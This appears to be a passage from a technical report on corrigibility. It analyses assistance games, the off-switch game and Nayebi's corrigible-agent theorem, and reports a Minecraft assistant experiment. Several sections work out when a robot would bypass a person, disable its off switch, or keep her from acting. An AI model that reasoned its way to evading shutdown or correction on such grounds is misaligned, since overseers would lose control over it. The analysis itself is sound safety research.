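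### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of

- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to each player
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants and that only she can see
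- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ, and which both players receive
- the probabilities of the starting states and of each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

The robot and the person both try to maximise the same expected total reward, but the robot has to infer θ from her actions. This gives her a reason to teach it, even if teaching makes her own work less efficient.

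For example, suppose a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she worked as though she were alone, she would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51.

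Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a decision problem for a single agent that can't see θ. The robot only has to keep track of the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, but exact solutions still take too much computation for most practical purposes.

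### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot in an assistance game would leave the switch enabled.

Suppose the care robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. There is an 80 per cent chance that the woman wants them gone, in which case throwing them out would be worth +10 to her. Otherwise the pile contains letters she is keeping, and losing them would be worth −20. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide.

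| The robot's choice | She wants them gone (0.8) | She wants to keep them (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

If she never makes a mistake, asking is best. It is worth 4 more than acting at once, because she prevents the loss of the letters.

The general theorem replaces these numbers with any probability distribution for U, the value of the action to her. The robot's incentive to ask, Δ, is the expected value of asking minus that of the better alternative. If she always makes the right decision,

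Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

In the example, this is the smaller of 8 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Economists know the same result as the principle that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

The theorem assumes that the robot's payoff is the woman's utility and that the robot chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that she knows whether the action is good for her and stops it only if it isn't, that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, and that her decision is the robot's only source of further information.

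Her decision must also depend on U. If she let the robot continue half the time, regardless of what it was about to do, asking her would be worth only 2. The robot would then do better to bypass her, just as it would protect itself from lightning.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability p, whichever decision is right. Asking is then worth

0.8 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.2 × p × 20 = 8 − 12p

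This is above 4 only when p is below 1/3. If she errs more often than that, a robot that serves her interests perfectly will throw out the papers without asking her.

The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she sometimes approves harmful actions but never stops good ones, asking her is still better than acting without asking, unless she approves everything, in which case the two are equal. But if her only mistake is stopping good actions, the robot has a reason to bypass her once she does so more than half the time.

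Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who err less often when more is at stake. Such a person lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example, asking is worth 5.4 if β is 10 and 3.9 if β is 20, so the robot would ask only in the first case. They think it is sometimes right not to ask. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

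### When the incentive to ask disappears

As a robot learns and becomes more certain, it has less reason to ask. Suppose the care robot has watched the woman for a year and is 99 per cent sure that she wants the papers gone. Acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, where p is her error rate, so the robot asks only if she makes fewer than about 2 mistakes in 100 decisions. If it were completely certain, any chance of her stopping a good action would be a reason to bypass her.

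Defenders can answer that if the robot's estimate of 99 per cent is accurate, it serves her better, on average, by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows her preferences exactly may not know something she does, such as that her passport is in the pile. The robot is then still uncertain about U, provided it allows for such facts. A designer could also make the robot less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

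These answers depend on the robot's probabilities being right. Suppose the true chance that she wants the papers gone is 80 per cent and she errs 10 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth 6.8. A robot that wrongly puts the chance at 99 per cent acts at once, which is worth only 4. So does a robot that has the right 80 per cent but wrongly puts her error rate at 40 per cent.

More observations can correct the first mistake if the robot initially assigned the truth some probability, which Bengio and colleagues' cautious checker also requires. They may not correct the second, because a record of her choices alone can't show which were errors. The designer could choose to assume that she seldom errs. In this example, the loss from that assumption is 0.8 if she errs 40 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 for the opposite mistake. However, the same assumption would make the car obey the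 toddler.

A wrong model of the person can even leave her with no way to correct the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person adds the third before the robot adds the last. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of only 20 per cent.

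If she puts her block on top, the robot concludes that she wants the mixed shape. If she puts it at the side, a robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would also start there half the time. The probability of the shape she wants rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns the mixed shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. Whenever its starting probability for the right shape is below one third, it builds the wrong shape whatever she does, even if she acts perfectly rationally.

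Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that treats her move as a message. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants the other shape. They prove that if the robot and the person both reason this way, the robot can build either shape from any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof covers games in which sending the message leaves her no worse off.

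But the person may not mean her move as a message. If 80 per cent of people want the mixed shape and half of them start at the side, the new robot builds the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the old one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That is true in the example, but people have to learn how to use that control.

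The off-switch theorem also fails if the robot can get its information elsewhere. If it could disable the switch, read the letters and then decide correctly, that would be worth 8, compared with 6.8 for asking a woman who errs 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model.

A robot that serves several people faces a further difficulty, because they may try to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied robots that maximise the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose. The daughter might exaggerate how much she cares about the pills so that the robot gives her wishes more weight. Fickinger and colleagues examined how far people will avoid such exaggeration if they have to bear the consequences of their choices.

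Finally, the theorem applies to a robot that calculates expected values exactly, whereas real robots use trained networks that approximate them. Training can also change the objective. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had trouble training an assistant with a standard learning method, partly because the shared reward depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. In some versions, they therefore rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting.

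Supporters can reply that engineers can use the theorem to decide what to train for, and that people can check whether the reward is the shared one. This is useful, but a network trained on the right reward may still behave differently from the ideal robot in situations the training didn't cover.

### Nayebi's theorem on corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the agent's objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty. A corrigible agent accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, leaves its off switch alone, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, which the table lists in order of priority, with example weights chosen for this report.

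| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch remains as usable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a range of other goals remain as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
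| The task | from −B to B, with B = 1 here | 1 |

The agent maximises the weighted sum. If it acts without approval, it can score at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. If it waits, it scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, so waiting is better whatever reward the task offers. Similar comparisons show that the best strategy is also truthful and has the least possible impact. The protection comes from the gaps between the weights, because the five scores are still added into one number.

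This result doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or on how often people err. It also avoids a problem that Garber and colleagues found in 2025, according to Nayebi: when the person and the robot each have information the other lacks, giving the person more information can make an ordinary off-switch robot less likely to wait.

But Nayebi's agent would wait for the toddler's permission too, and he proves that a corrigible agent needn't be beneficial. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything, the agent asks permission and then takes the harmful action. To prove that the agent does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes that the person stops every action she can expect to be worse than shutting down. He also assumes that the expected value of shutting down isn't negative, which may be false for a care robot when the woman is leaning on its arm.

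A real agent would have to learn the five scores, and it would make mistakes. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_plan + 4 × ε_model)

The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. ε_plan measures how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, ε_model is the error in the learned total score, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example, C is 3.2 if even the smallest impact scores −0.5 or worse. If both errors are 0.001, the agent fails in at most 1.6 per cent of decisions.

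The abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the proof requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. A network that is wrong by 100 points in one situation in a million, and exactly right in all the others, has a mean squared error of only 0.01, yet an agent that searches for high scores may steer toward that one situation. Engineers can measure average error on test data, but it is much harder to limit the largest error over all situations.

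Nayebi extends the result to many decisions in a row, but the bound then grows quickly. Unless designers cap the rewards, the proof requires the agent to discount the future steeply, with γ below 1/3 at best. With γ = 0.3, the bound for ten decisions contains the factor

1 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.3² + … + 1/0.3⁹ ≈ 73,000

A care robot that makes ten decisions a second would reach this after one second. Unless the learning errors are extremely small, the bound on the probability of failure is then above 1, so it rules nothing out. The real probability may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

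The guarantee of benefit over many decisions is even weaker. It requires the task to be worth at least B on average in every situation where the agent behaves safely. Since B is also the most that any step can be worth, every step must be worth exactly B, and the formula then allows no learning error.

Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, he uses the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

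When the number of steps is limited, he proposes simulating the agent repeatedly and counting violations, which takes a manageable amount of time. But the test in his proof accepts an agent if the average result is below one quarter, so it would usually pass a robot that violates the rules in one run out of 100. Under the 3/n rule, the maker would need many more runs to rule out rarer violations.

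Nayebi calls his framework for corrigibility the first that can be implemented. Holtman had already proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that a safety layer makes agents corrigible in a large set of model worlds without hostile forces, and had run such agents in a simulator. Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five scores in language models but reports no experiment. He says work is under way to extend the low-impact objective to robots, whose movements vary continuously.

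### Experiments with assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game in a version of the block-building computer game Minecraft. A person and an AI assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct action and lose a point for each wrong one.

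The assistant uses a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues created a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with a planner. The simulated person built at about the same speed as the real people.

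They compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. The first three columns of figures come from houses built with the simulated person, and the last gives real players' ratings on a five-point scale.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
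| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study with real players, participants built the same house five times, once for practice and once under each of the four conditions in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They also liked how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

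The experiment shows that an approximate solution to a large assistance game can help real people. It didn't test the off-switch theorem, because the game has no off switch. The houses in the test were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as those in training, so its starting probabilities were about right. Mistakes also did little harm, since a player can remove a wrong block with one action.

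*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a person and an assistant who play repeatedly could learn to cooperate. It gives efficient algorithms that limit how far their total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned. But the person has to follow an algorithm too, and the woman in the corridor is unlikely to do so.

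Assistance games can also describe physical robots. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), the state is the position of a robot's joints, and the person's actions are the speeds she commands. She knows whether she wants a notepad or a marker, and the robot must infer which from her steering.

### Incentives and brakes

The theorems concern the incentives of an agent designed in a particular way, even when the game is about joint positions. In the general form of a guarantee, φ would now be "the robot gains nothing by keeping the woman from its off switch". The assumptions A would cover the robot's payoff, its probabilities and the woman's mistakes, but not the floor, the brakes or the distance sensor.

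In the off-switch game, shutting down takes effect at once and has a value of zero, but a robot driving towards her at 0.8 metres per second on a wet floor needs 0.64 metres to stop after she presses the switch. If she is half a metre away, it hits her even though it obeys the switch. The robot may also have driven there without first checking with her, because its sensor missed the legs of her walking frame and its software treated the corridor as certainly empty.

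The stopping theorem has the opposite limitation, because it holds for any robot that obeys the braking rule on a dry floor, including one that would disable its off switch to finish cleaning.
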